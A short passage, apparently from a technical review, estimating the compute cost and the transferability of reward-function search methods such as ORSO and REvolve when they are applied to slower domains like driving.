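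Some of the methods would be hard to transfer to slower domains. EvoNav's short runs have 1/1,250 as many steps as its full runs. For *REvolve*'s driving task, the same ratio would give short runs of 400 steps, less than half of one test drive. If ORSO's best saving applied to that task, a search would need 700 GPU-hours instead of 5,600. But with one policy training at a time, the search would take 29 days, compared with 15 days for the original search on 16 GPUs. ORSO also needs a new task score after every short period of training, which is impractical when the scores come from human judges.

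Checking a score based on less training is also most expensive where the score would be most useful. To find out whether it ranks 20 candidates correctly, a group has to train all 20 fully. At the speeds reported earlier, that would take 12 GPU-hours ($24) for the AllegroHand and 1,000 GPU-hours ($2,000) for the driving task. A group could check the method in a fast simulator first, but a method that ranks candidates correctly there might not do so in a slower domain with different sensors and a different learning algorithm.
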